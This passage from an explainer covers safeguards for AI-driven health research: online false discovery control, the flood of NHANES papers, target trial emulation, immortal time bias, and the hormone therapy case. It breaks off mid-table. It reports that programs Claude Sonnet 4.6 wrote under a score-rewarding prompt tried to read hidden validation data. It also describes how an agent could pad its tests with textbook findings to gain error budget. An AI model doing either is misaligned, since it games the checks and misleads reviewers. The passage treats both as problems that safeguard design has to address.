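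The first hypothesis has a threshold of 0.00027. Its p-value is 0.00009, so it counts as a discovery, and the deposit raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The second p-value is 0.048, which would pass at 0.05 but fails here. With no new deposit, the third threshold drops to 0.00057. The third p-value, 0.00001, still passes, so the fourth threshold rises to 0.0029.

The expected number of false positives cannot exceed the sum of the thresholds the agent has used. Since the starting budget and the deposits never total more than 0.05 per discovery, false positives should make up at most 5% of the discoveries on average. The full guarantee requires valid p-values, and the p-values of the false hypotheses must be independent of the rest. A later method, SAFFRON, takes nothing from the budget for a test whose p-value falls below a chosen level such as 0.5, as *Online multiple hypothesis testing*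 (2022) explains. It therefore loses less of the budget when many of the hypotheses are true.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true. A fixed threshold of 0.05 gave about 128 true discoveries and 90 false ones (41% false), with 64% power. LORD gave about 58 true discoveries and, on average, less than one false one (1.1% false), with 29% power. Whether LORD's shorter list is worth the missed discoveries depends on the cost of following up a lead. If each lead needs a trial, the shorter list is clearly better.

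Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, found a similar trade-off when AI systems actually searched for patterns in the behavior of other AI models. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of their discoveries were false. A correction that tolerates dependent tests brought the rate close to the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Health data may give different rates, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a capable model will control false discoveries without being required to.

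An instruction to keep a budget is easy to ignore, so Sargsyan built the budget into the software. A controlling program gives the agent a single function for testing a hypothesis. The function runs the test, calculates the threshold from the history, decides the result and updates the budget, and the agent can't do any of these steps separately. The program also fixes the statistical test in advance and keeps the validation data away from the agent's code, with a separate portion for each hypothesis.

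Sargsyan tested whether the data could be kept away by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs under a prompt that rewarded only high validation scores and encouraged it to load any validation data it could find. Every working program tried to open the hidden file. They all succeeded when the file was on the disk and failed when the operating system made it invisible to them. Under an ordinary prompt, none of the programs tried to open it. Sargsyan tested this barrier separately and had not yet connected it to the main system.

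The budget limits false discoveries only if the p-values are valid. In one case study, a faulty test produced three discoveries that passed LORD's strict thresholds, while a valid test produced none. The faulty test treated overlapping slices of data as independent, and it gave a positive result 37% of the time when there was no difference. *Fisher-R1* showed that agents can get even a single test wrong, so a reviewer needs to check the tests themselves as well as the number of tests.

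Sargsyan's design also needs a lot of data. If 200 hypotheses shared one round of a survey of 10,000 people, each would get 50 people. If a team reuses the same data instead, the p-values depend on what the agent has already seen, and the guarantee no longer holds. The same problem arises if the agent can look at the data before it proposes a hypothesis, as in Zhu and Wang's HLER. A budget that began with the first formal test would leave out every correlation the agent had looked at but chosen not to test.

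Another weakness is that an agent could pad its tests with associations that everyone already accepts, such as smoking and lung cancer, and use the error allowance gained from those discoveries for speculative tests. Nineteen textbook facts and one false new finding meet a 5% target for false discoveries, even though the only new finding is wrong. A reviewer should therefore check which earlier discoveries supplied the allowance for the one in the paper.

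### What happened with NHANES

Nobody tracks and limits the total number of hypotheses that research teams test on the same public data. The best-documented result of this comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and examines around 10,000 people every two years and publishes the data for anyone to download.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched PubMed and Scopus for papers whose titles contained "NHANES", a form of "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 341 papers from 147 journals, all published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024, that reported a statistically significant link between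 a single predictor and a health condition.

There were about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Part of this growth may reflect a change in titles. Spick and colleagues found that "NHANES" appeared in the titles of 21.5% of papers using the survey in 2022 and 43.4% in 2025, so a title search would have found more papers even if the total had stayed the same. The total number of papers using the survey also grew 2.4-fold from 2022 to 2025.

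Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, 24 of them from 2023 or 2024. The predictors included blood cadmium, muscle mass, dietary vitamin C and poor dental health. None of the papers corrected for the tests in the others. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to the 28 results as a single set, 13 remained significant. The result for vitamin D, the subject of the two opposed agents in Fa and Culjak's experiment, lost significance when its p-value rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

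Some of the 13 survivors may be false, and some of the other 15 may be true. A larger problem is that the total of 28 counts only tests that produced a positive paper. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the true number of hypotheses. With a total of 28, the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would keep every result, because the largest p-value is 0.044 and its limit is 0.05. If researchers had tried 217 predictors and the rest had come out negative, the same procedure would keep 13. The figure of 217 comes from *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), which listed that many exposures for a later search of NHANES papers.

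The choice of which years of data to analyze is another reason for doubt. Suchak and colleagues found that 10 of 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation used only some of the available years without justifying the choice. Two papers linked the measure to diabetes, one using 2003 to 2018 and the other 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Some omissions were minor, such as the last two years in the papers on kidney stones and overactive bladder. But the ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 alone contain 55 unbroken runs of years, and trying several runs for one hypothesis adds tests that a count of hypotheses would miss.

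Suchak and colleagues inferred AI use from the sudden growth in papers after 2021, the formulaic designs and the ease of feeding NHANES into automated software, but they did not measure it in any of the 341 papers. Other explanations fit too. Free software packages for extracting the data would also speed up human authors. Of the 316 papers since 2021, 292 had a primary author affiliated with an institution in China, compared with 2 of the 25 before. Suchak and colleagues suggest that publishing incentives or small groups producing papers in bulk may be responsible.

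Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's pairing of exposure and outcome, and the yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. They then used language models to produce three rewrites of published papers with altered numbers. Each took about two hours, and a standard plagiarism checker would not have flagged any of them. This shows that AI could produce such papers, but Maupin and colleagues say their counts don't show how the published ones were produced. Even so, PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based solely on NHANES, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026).

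### Whether to correct at all

Kenneth Rothman, the founding editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) against routinely correcting for the number of comparisons. A correction that prevents false positives also causes researchers to miss real effects. Rothman also thought that routine correction depends on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for anything we observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws which observation can uncover.

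It can also be hard to decide which tests to count. *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing* (Sjölander and Vansteelandt, 2019) discusses a study of 277 Swedes on whether changes in a grandparent's early food supply affected grandchildren's deaths from heart disease. The researchers tested eight combinations of grandparent and grandchild's sex. One was significant, with a hazard ratio of 2.69 for the granddaughters of paternal grandmothers (p = 0.04), and this result became the study's title. A critic corrected for 24 tests, including 16 from a secondary analysis. Sjölander and Vansteelandt reply that, on this logic, anyone could make a significant finding nonsignificant by running enough extra tests afterwards.

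They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from how plausible each effect is and uses related results to adjust each estimate. For example, a grandmother's diet that harmed granddaughters would probably harm grandsons too. The estimate for grandsons was 0.64, in the opposite direction, which is a better reason to doubt the 2.69 for granddaughters than the number of rows in a table. The approach requires someone to state the prior probabilities, which is difficult for thousands of machine-generated hypotheses.

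Rothman's argument works best when the hypotheses are few and well motivated. If half of them are true, 94% of positive results are true without any correction, and correcting mostly discards real findings. The argument works badly for a machine search, even if the universal null hypothesis is false. In the example of 10,000 tests, 100 effects were real, yet 86% of the positive results were false. Missing a real effect also does less harm when the data are on file and someone can test the hypothesis again, whereas a false lead could result in a wasted trial.

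*When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that answers most of the remaining objections. Researchers should correct if, and only if, they emphasize some results because their p-values are small, and they should count all the tests they selected those results from. For example, a researcher who tests ten foods and writes a paper about the one with the smallest p-value has to correct for ten, but would not need to correct if they reported all ten in equal detail and drew no conclusion from the significant ones. The Swedish authors chose the result in their title from eight, so the main analysis should correct for eight.

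An agent that searches a dataset and writes up what it finds is always selecting in this way. The count should include every hypothesis it could have written up, including those from abandoned sessions and any correlations it looked at before choosing. If the authors can't supply the log, a reviewer can multiply the number of plausible predictors by the number of outcomes. For NHANES, Maupin and colleagues list 217 exposures and 162 outcomes, which make 35,154 pairs. At a threshold of 0.05, about 1,760 of them would be significant by chance if none were real, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0000014. Geneticists adopted an even stricter threshold, 0.00000005, after their field produced many findings that nobody could reproduce.

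## Rewriting the claim as a trial: target trial emulation

A result can have a tiny p-value, pass every correction for multiple testing and still be wrong because the analyst compared the wrong people or started follow-up on the wrong day. A reviewer can find many of these errors by asking which randomized trial would have answered the question, writing down its protocol, and checking the analysis against it. This method is called target trial emulation because the analyst uses existing records to imitate an imagined trial, the target trial. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) divides the protocol into seven components.

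### Writing the protocol

Suppose an AI analyst searches a database of insurance claims and reports that people who use angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs, a common type of blood pressure drug) have 30% less dementia than people who don't. Nobody could run a trial from that sentence, because it leaves out when the users started the drug, who the non-users were and how long follow-up lasted. This table adds those details.

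| Component | In the trial | In the insurance records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 65 to 80, with high blood pressure, no dementia and no ARB in the past two years | At least two years of earlier records, with a code for high blood pressure, no code for dementia and no ARB prescription |
| Treatment strategies | Start an ARB and stay on it unless a serious side effect occurs, or don't start one | A first ARB prescription, or none |
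| Assignment | Chance decides, and patients know their group | Doctors and patients decided, so the analyst adjusts for recorded differences such as age, diabetes and past strokes |
| Follow-up | From assignment until dementia, death, loss of contact or five years | The same, starting on the day a person qualifies and either starts the drug or doesn't |
| Outcome | A new diagnosis of dementia | A first dementia code |
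| Causal contrast | The effect of being told to start the drug, and the effect of taking it as instructed | The effect of starting the drug, and the effect of starting and continuing |
| Analysis plan | Compare the five-year risk of dementia between the groups | The same, after adjusting for differences at the start and for people who stop or disappear |

An eligibility rule has to be something a recruiter could check on the day a person joins. "Filled at least three prescriptions" fails because nobody knows on the first day whether a person will come back for the third. The records also limit which trial the analyst can imitate. Hernán and Robins give the example of a trial that would exclude women whose mammograms show calcium deposits. Insurance claims may show that a woman had a mammogram but not what it found, so the analyst has to imitate a trial that includes those women and consider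 whether it still answers a useful question.

A doctor must be able to assign the treatment strategies. The lecture slides *Target Trial Emulation* (Mittleman, 2026) give an example that fails this requirement, a study comparing people whose body mass index is above 25 with people below it. A trial couldn't assign someone a body mass index. It could assign a diet, a drug or an operation, and each might affect health differently. Many of the predictors in the NHANES papers, such as blood cadmium and muscle mass, have the same problem.

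Recorded outcomes can be biased because doctors usually know what their patients take. Someone on a new blood pressure drug may see a doctor more often, and the doctor may notice memory problems sooner, which would make the drug look harmful. Hernán and Robins also point out that a code for breast cancer in a patient's records may mean only that a doctor suspected it and ordered a test.

The causal contrast is the part authors most often leave out. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people stick to it. The per-protocol effect is the effect of following the treatment as the protocol describes. Insurance records rarely show what a doctor intended, so the closest match to the intention-to-treat effect is a comparison of people who do and don't start the drug. If half of the ARB users quit within a year, this comparison will probably understate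 the drug's effect on those who continue. The per-protocol effect is harder to estimate because people quit for reasons, such as failing memory, that also predict dementia.

### Time zero and immortal time

In a randomized trial, a person qualifies, receives a treatment assignment and begins follow-up on practically the same day, called time zero. Medical records don't mark such a day, so the analyst has to choose one for each person, and a bad choice can make a treatment that does nothing appear to have a large effect.

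In a hypothetical group of 2,000 newly diagnosed patients, half are due to start a drug at month 6 and the other half will never take it. The drug has no effect on survival, and every six months 10% of the patients still alive die.

| | Due to start at month 6 | Never due to start |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at diagnosis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths in months 0 to 6 | 100 | 100 |
| Alive at month 6 | 900 | 900 |
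| Deaths in months 6 to 12 | 90 | 90 |

An analyst who counts anyone who ever starts the drug as a user finds 900 users, of whom 90 died. The other 1,100 patients count as non-users, and 290 of them died, including the 100 who died while waiting to start. The risks are 10% and 26.4%, for a relative risk of 0.38, so the drug appears to prevent more than 60% of deaths even though it has no effect.

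The users' first six months are immortal time. Anyone who died then never became a user, so no user could die in that period. Adjustment can't remove this bias, because both groups were equally ill at the start. Corrections for multiple testing can't either, because the p-value is about 10⁻²⁰, far below even the threshold that geneticists use.

Starting everyone's follow-up at month 6 fixes this. Each group then has 900 patients and 90 deaths, so the relative risk is 1.0.

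*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (2026) distinguishes between crediting the waiting time to the drug and dropping it from the analysis. Dropping it still leaves some of the bias. Suppose the analyst drops it by starting the users' clock at month 6 and the non-users' clock at diagnosis, then compares death rates per half-year. The users have 90 deaths in 900 half-years, a rate of 10%. The non-users have 290 deaths in 2,000 half-years, or 14.5%, because their deaths still include the 100 patients who died waiting. The ratio is 0.69, so the drug still seems to prevent almost a third of deaths.

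*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases in which correcting the start of follow-up removed the apparent effect. In a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the hazard ratio was 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64) when the analysis included immortal time and 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28) when it did not. The corrected estimate was compatible with the result of a randomized trial.

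The bias can also make a treatment look harmful. Some studies of colon cancer grouped patients by how many months of chemotherapy they completed. Patients who die early can't complete a long course, so short courses looked deadly. A reconstruction of that approach gave a hazard ratio of 3.33, while a corrected analysis gave 0.96, the same as in a large trial. The exact match was partly luck, since the interval around the corrected estimate ran from 0.43 to 2.14, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

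### Designs that keep the clocks aligned

A study that includes people already taking a drug has a different problem with time zero. Anyone the drug harmed early on has already died, fallen ill or quit, so the remaining users tolerate it well. A new-user design avoids this by following only people who are just starting the drug, usually after checking that they haven't taken it for a year or two. Switching to this design was the main change in the reanalysis of the hormone therapy data.

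New users have an obvious time zero, the date of the first prescription, but people who never start have no such date. One solution is to use an active comparator, a different drug for the same condition. The analyst could compare people starting an ARB with people starting a calcium channel blocker, another common blood pressure drug. Both groups then have a first prescription, and in both a doctor thought the patient's blood pressure needed treatment, so they are likely to be more alike than users and non-users. But this comparison only estimates the effect of one drug relative to the other. If both lowered the risk of dementia equally, the relative risk would be 1, and a careless reader might conclude that ARBs do nothing.

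Where no suitable comparison drug exists, the analyst can imitate a sequence of trials, one starting each week or month. In each trial, the treated group is the people who start the drug in that period, and the comparison group is the eligible people who haven't started, even if some start later. Hansford and colleagues illustrate this with 600 people, of whom 100 start in the first week, 50 in the second and 100 in the third. The three trials have 600, 500 and 450 participants, so the pooled analysis has 1,550 entries. These come from only 600 people, so the analyst has to widen the confidence interval to allow for the repetition.

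One study reported an odds ratio of 0.23 for lung cancer in people who took statins for more than four years, compared with non-users. It included existing users and grouped people by how long they ended up taking the drug, which creates immortal time. Researchers who later emulated a sequence of trials found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05), in line with the randomized evidence.

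Some treatments allow a delay. A patient with lung cancer may have surgery at any time in the six months after diagnosis, so on the day of diagnosis nobody can tell whether the patient belongs in the surgery group. Cloning, censoring and weighting solves this by putting each patient in both groups. Applied to the 2,000 patients above, it compares "start the drug by month 6" with "never start":

1. Clone. The analyst makes two copies of each patient and puts one in each group, so each group has 2,000. The 200 deaths in the first six months count in both groups, and neither gains an advantage from them.
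2. Censor. At month 6, 900 patients start the drug, and their copies leave the "never start" group. The other 900 survivors don't start, and their copies leave the "start" group. Each group keeps 900 people.
3. Weight. Half of the survivors have left each group, so each remaining copy counts as two people. The 90 deaths in the next six months count as 180.

Each group now has 380 deaths among 2,000 patients. The risk is 19% in both, so the relative risk is 1.0. The 19% is also the true one-year risk, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

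Every survivor in this example was equally likely to start the drug, so they all get the same weight. In real data, the analyst has to estimate each person's weight from recorded characteristics, and the estimate will be wrong if the records don't show why people started. Because the two groups begin as identical copies, the method can estimate only a per-protocol effect, not an intention-to-treat effect.

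### How often studies get time zero wrong, and what TARGET asks for

Nguyen, Engleton and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data*, examined 77 treatment studies published in leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. In 19 of them (25%), eligibility, treatment and follow-up were not aligned. Six more (8%) reported too little to judge whether they were aligned. Of the 19 misaligned studies, 14 proposed no solution and the other five used inadequate ones. The median study had 24,000 participants. Fifty of the 77 did not specify a causal contrast.

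Two of the 19 misaligned studies examined dementia. One compared the antidepressant trazodone with other antidepressants in 424,996 people. Follow-up started at the first prescription, but only people with a second prescription could enter the study, so anyone who developed dementia between the two was left out. Since the rule applied to both groups, the error may have been small. The other compared atrial fibrillation patients who took blood thinners with those who didn't. It began follow-up 30 days after diagnosis, when the treated patients were already on the drug. Nguyen and colleagues did not try to measure how much these errors changed the results.

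Less selective samples look worse. *Characteristics of non-randomised studies of drug treatments* (Yaacoub et al., 2024) assessed 200 drug studies published in the summer of 2022. It found at least one possible bias of this kind in 70%, including immortal time in 42% and existing users in 24%, even though the team had already excluded reports that had no comparison group or did not adjust for confounding. Only 3% had an available protocol. Language models learn study design partly from this literature, which may help explain why the models in the CAUSALVERIFY tests did much better with a reference design than with their own.

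In 2025, JAMA and the BMJ published a reporting checklist, the TARGET statement, in which Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, list 21 items that authors should report. At its center are two matching sets of entries. One describes each part of the target trial, and the other describes how the data represent that part. TARGET also adds an entry for the assumptions behind the causal claim, such as that the analyst has measured every important confounder. Authors should also:

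- state in the abstract that the data are observational, and avoid the phrase "emulated trial", which readers could mistake for a real one
- report how many people they assessed, found eligible and placed in each group
- give absolute risks as well as ratios
- show how the result changes under other reasonable choices
- explain where the analysis departs from the target trial

The last item matters because some departures from the target trial are unavoidable. *The Ideal Trial* (2026) describes an attempt to answer a question about asthma using HealthNuts, an Australian study of infants. The target trial would follow children from birth, but HealthNuts recruited them at 11 to 15 months. If something unrecorded affected both which families joined and which children developed asthma, the comparison could be biased before the analysis began.

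The most useful thing a reviewer can request is the table with the trial in one column and the data in the other. *Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes* (2026) shows how specific this table can be. The trial column gives numerical limits for kidney function and blood potassium, and the data column gives the diagnosis codes, the equation for kidney function and the laboratory tests that supply the numbers. Another researcher with the same database could check each entry.

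A completed table doesn't guarantee a sensible question. *Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL* (2026), which studies an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels, follows TARGET. Its table lists the treatment as "Change the NOTCH3 mutation" and the assignment as "Randomized", even in the column for the observational data. No doctor could have assigned these patients a mutation, and nobody randomized them. Cashin and colleagues warn that TARGET guides reporting and doesn't measure quality, so an AI system could write fluent answers to all 21 items for a study that makes no sense.

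*Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025) announced that PLOS Medicine now asks that new emulation studies follow the TARGET reporting guideline. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026) reviewed 49 emulation studies and found that only 16 had used any reporting guidance. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* (2025) found that 38% of the 47 studies that claimed to emulate a trial never specified the trial's protocol.

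### Emulations that AI systems carry out

Researchers have tested language models mostly on turning a finished protocol into code. THESEUS is an example from OHDSI, an international network that builds shared software for analyzing health records. It converts a written description of a study into a structured specification, and then into code (*Introducing THESEUS*). The developers tested it with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They counted the code as accurate if it ran without an error (OHDSI poster, 2026). That is a weak test, since the code that produced the relative risk of 0.38 above would also pass it.

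*VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Mayo Clinic that takes a protocol, finds the relevant tables in a hospital database and builds the patient groups. The system gives the language model written instructions about local data conventions, such as whether a table lists the drugs that doctors ordered or the drugs that patients received. At each step, it provides only the instructions that apply.

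The team wrote 24 protocols and tested each in four artificial databases. One was simple, and the other three had look-alike tables, conflicting dates or a catalog of 1,024 tables. Each run had to produce five outputs, including every patient's treatment group and time zero, and all five had to match the correct answer exactly. The team gave each run one clarification of the protocol, then let it revise its work.

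| What the model had to work with | Correct runs in the three harder databases |
|---|---|
| Only the description of the database | 0 of 144 |
| Data dictionaries and background documents | 0 of 144 |
| The local instructions, which it searched for itself | 87 of 144 (60%) |
| The local instructions, supplied step by step | 137 of 144 (95%) |

The model was GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off, so current models would probably do better in every row. But even a much better model can't work out by reasoning alone which of two tables a particular hospital considers reliable, so someone at the hospital has to write that down.

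Li and colleagues also adapted two earlier systems, EmulatRx and HealthFlow, to the database with 1,024 tables. HealthFlow's programs ran without error in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one produced a fully correct set of outputs. EmulatRx's programs ran in 23 attempts and none was correct, while VirtualTrialHarness's were correct in 44. Many of the failed programs returned an empty list of patients. Because Li and colleagues built the benchmark and adapted the earlier systems themselves, the comparison may favor their own system. The finding that code can run without selecting the right patients is more reliable, and it agrees with the earlier tests of AI-written analyses.

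Across all four databases, the clarification corrected 19 incorrect runs but made 11 correct runs incorrect. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the researchers rechecked the patient groups after the last protocol change.

Real requests were harder for the system. For 13 Mayo Clinic studies, it selected 61% of the tables that human analysts had used in their code, compared with 27% without the local instructions. The analysts' code is an imperfect standard because the physicians changed their requests along the way.

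People still make the main decisions at the Mayo Clinic. Physicians confirm the research question, the treatment strategies, the clinical definitions and the estimand, which is the exact effect the study aims to measure. Analysts check the choice of tables, the links between them and the number of patients lost at each step. Five analysts estimated that a typical study takes them a median of 40 hours without the system and 28 with it. The benchmarks end once the system has built the patient groups, so they don't test whether it would reach the right answer about a treatment.

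Habibdoust and Song (2025), in *TrialCalibre*, propose a team of AI agents that would emulate a completed trial, measure how far the emulation's result was from the trial's, and use that difference to correct a second emulation on a question no trial has answered. They report no results, and the correction would work only if both emulations had the same errors.

Other tools help a person with the design. *Tool for Implementing TArget Trial emulatioN (TITAN)*, from the Paris research center CRESS, warns users when eligibility, treatment and follow-up don't line up. *TARGET Protocol Extractor Launch Page* describes a tool that the informatics researcher Todd Johnson built on Claude. It reads a published study and reconstructs the trial that the study implies. Such a tool could give a reviewer a first draft of the table, but the reviewer would still need to check its dates against the paper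 and the code.

### What the method cannot balance

Suppose the ARB study includes only new users, starts each person's follow-up when they become eligible and are assigned to a treatment group, and reports all 21 TARGET items. Suppose also that ARBs have no effect on dementia, and that doctors hesitate to prescribe a new drug to frail patients. Of 1,000 people who start an ARB, 100 are frail, compared with 300 of 1,000 people who don't. Over five years, 20% of frail people and 5% of the others develop dementia.

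Dementia develops in 65 starters (20 frail, 45 not frail) and 95 non-starters (60 frail, 35 not frail). The relative risk is 0.68, close to the 30% reduction the AI analyst reported. If the database recorded frailty, adjusting for it would remove the difference, but insurance claims often don't record it.

Random assignment would have balanced frailty, but target trial emulation can't, because it can balance only what someone measured. Hernán and Robins warn that this problem may be especially serious when a drug is compared with no treatment. It is also why Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, thinks that even the word "emulation" overstates what the method can do.

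AI could reduce the problem by reading doctors' notes, which often mention frailty that no code records. But Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *Information Set Emulation*, warn that an AI system might extract frailty from a discharge summary written after the treatment, when the patient's condition already reflected its result. Adjusting for that frailty would bias the comparison. They propose that every extracted feature carry a record of its source, the time it describes and whether the doctor could have known it when choosing the treatment. Features that might reflect later events would stay out of the main analysis. They have tested the idea only on synthetic data, and even if it works on real records, it can recover only what someone wrote down.

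## Hormone therapy and heart disease: a claim put through the redesign

In the 1980s and 1990s, millions of American women took hormones after menopause, partly because doctors believed that estrogen protected the heart. Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which surveyed 121,700 nurses about their health in 1976 and sent them a new questionnaire every two years. Randomized trials later did not find this protection. Researchers then reanalyzed the nurses' records as if they came from a series of trials. Few other cases allow a comparison of an original claim, a redesigned analysis of the same data, and a trial.

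### The claim and why people believed it

Stampfer, Colditz and colleagues followed 48,470 of the nurses for up to ten years and reported the results in 1991 in *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease*. Women currently taking estrogen had 0.56 times the risk of major coronary disease compared with women who had never taken it (confidence interval 0.40 to 0.80). Major coronary disease meant a heart attack or a death from coronary heart disease.

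The obvious objection was that hormone users were healthier to begin with, so the team looked for groups in which users and non-users should be more alike. Among women who had recently seen a doctor, the relative risk was 0.45. Among women who didn't smoke, weren't among the heaviest tenth, and had no diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, it was 0.53. In *Estrogen Found to Reduce Risk of Heart Disease*, the Los Angeles Times called this the most reliable evidence to date.

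The estimate held up as the study grew. In 2000, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues reported on 70,533 women, with 20 years of follow-up and 1,258 coronary events, in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*. The relative risk for current users was 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71). It was 0.55 for estrogen alone and 0.64 for estrogen combined with progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining of the uterus from cancer. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies and found similar relative risks, 0.70 for estrogen alone and 0.66 for the combination.

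There was also a biological explanation, since women have less heart disease before menopause than after it, and estrogen improves cholesterol levels. Stampfer, Willett and colleagues gave both reasons in *A Prospective Study of Postmenopausal Estrogen Therapy and Coronary Heart Disease* in 1985, but they also mentioned that investigators had stopped giving estrogen to men who had survived a heart attack because the men developed more coronary disease. In the same year, researchers on the Framingham Study, a long-running cohort in Massachusetts, reported that estrogen seemed to raise women's risk.

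Prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took estrogen, with or without progestin (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). Many of them wanted relief from hot flashes or protection against bone loss, which hormones provide, so the heart claim explains only part of this use.

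### What the trials found

The first large trial enrolled women who already had coronary disease. *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention* (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, 1998) reported the results of the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), which gave 2,763 women a combined pill or a placebo for an average of 4.1 years. Observational studies had found 35% to 80% fewer repeat events in hormone users. In HERS, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, a relative hazard of 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22).

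The hormones improved cholesterol, as expected from the biological argument, but did not reduce heart disease overall. Compared with placebo, the harmful kind of cholesterol fell by 11% and the protective kind rose by 10%. The relative hazard for heart disease averaged 0.99, but it declined over time, from 1.52 in the first year to 1.00 in the second, 0.87 in the third and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. In the first four months it was 2.30.

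The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) ran two hormone trials in mostly healthy women. One gave the combined pill or a placebo to 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who still had a uterus. The safety board recommended stopping this trial in May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, mainly because of breast cancer. The other trial gave estrogen alone or a placebo to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy and so did not need progestin. It ended in 2004, after an average of 6.8 years. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) gives the figures for the combined pill.

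| Outcome | Estrogen plus progestin: hazard ratio | Estrogen plus progestin: change per 10,000 women per year | Estrogen alone: hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 7 more | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12) |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 8 more | 1.39 (1.10 to 1.77) |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) | 8 more | 1.34 (0.87 to 2.06) |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 8 more | 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) |
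| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | 5 fewer | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.91) |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.18) | no clear change | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

Estrogen alone caused 12 more strokes and prevented 6 hip fractures per 10,000 women per year. For the combined pill, a later count of the coronary events, with a few more months of data, lowered the hazard ratio to 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54). The excess was again largest in the first year, when the hazard ratio was 1.81.

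Taking the combined pill for a year raised a woman's absolute risk of a heart attack by less than one in a thousand. But a drug for preventing disease in healthy people has to do more good than harm, and millions of women were taking this one.

The 0.56 from 1991 and the 1.29 from 2002 concern different treatments, so comparing them, as people often do, makes the error look larger than it was. The 1991 claim was about estrogen, and the matching trial found 0.91, with an interval that excludes a reduction of more than 25%. The 1.29 is for the combined pill, and the better match for it is the 0.64 that Grodstein and colleagues reported in 2000. For that treatment, the observational study pointed to a large benefit, but the trial found harm. A reviewer who writes the treatment into the claim, as the first check requires, avoids this confusion.

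### Running the nurses' data as a series of trials

The original analyses compared current users with women who had never taken hormones. A trial can only assign people to start taking hormones, not to be current users.

In the Nurses' Health Study, a woman's hormone-use status for each two-year period came from the questionnaire at its beginning. Suppose a nurse reports in June that she has never taken hormones, starts them in July, and has a heart attack in December. The analysis counts her heart attack among those of the never-users. If she has no heart attack, she first appears as a user on the next questionnaire, after nearly two years on the drug. The investigators chose this rule so that a woman's illness could not influence how she reported her hormone use. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that it underestimated how long women had taken hormones by about a year on average and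 limited what they could learn about the first months of use.

An invented example shows how much this can matter when a drug does its harm early. Two groups of 1,000 women each include 100 with diseased arteries, who are the only ones at risk. One group takes hormones and has 50 heart attacks in the first year, while the other has 20. After that, hormones have no effect, and a fifth of the remaining vulnerable women have a heart attack in the second year. That makes 10 of the 50 left in the hormone group and 16 of the 80 left in the other. Over both years the hormone group has 60 heart attacks against 36, a relative risk of 1.67. An analyst who sees only the second year compares 10 in 950 with 16 in 980 and finds a relative risk of 0.64. The drug seems protective in the second year because its early harm left fewer vulnerable women in the hormone group.

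Hernán, Alonso and colleagues applied the design of the WHI trial of the combined pill to the nurses' data in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They treated the records as a sequence of new-user trials, each comparing eligible women who started estrogen plus progestin with eligible women who didn't. The main analysis was by intention to treat, so every woman stayed in her original group.

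Because many women did not keep to their original choice, Hernán and colleagues also estimated the per-protocol effect. They gave more weight to women who kept to their choice but resembled those who didn't.

| Women and period | Starting versus not starting | Starting and continuing versus never taking |
|---|---|---|
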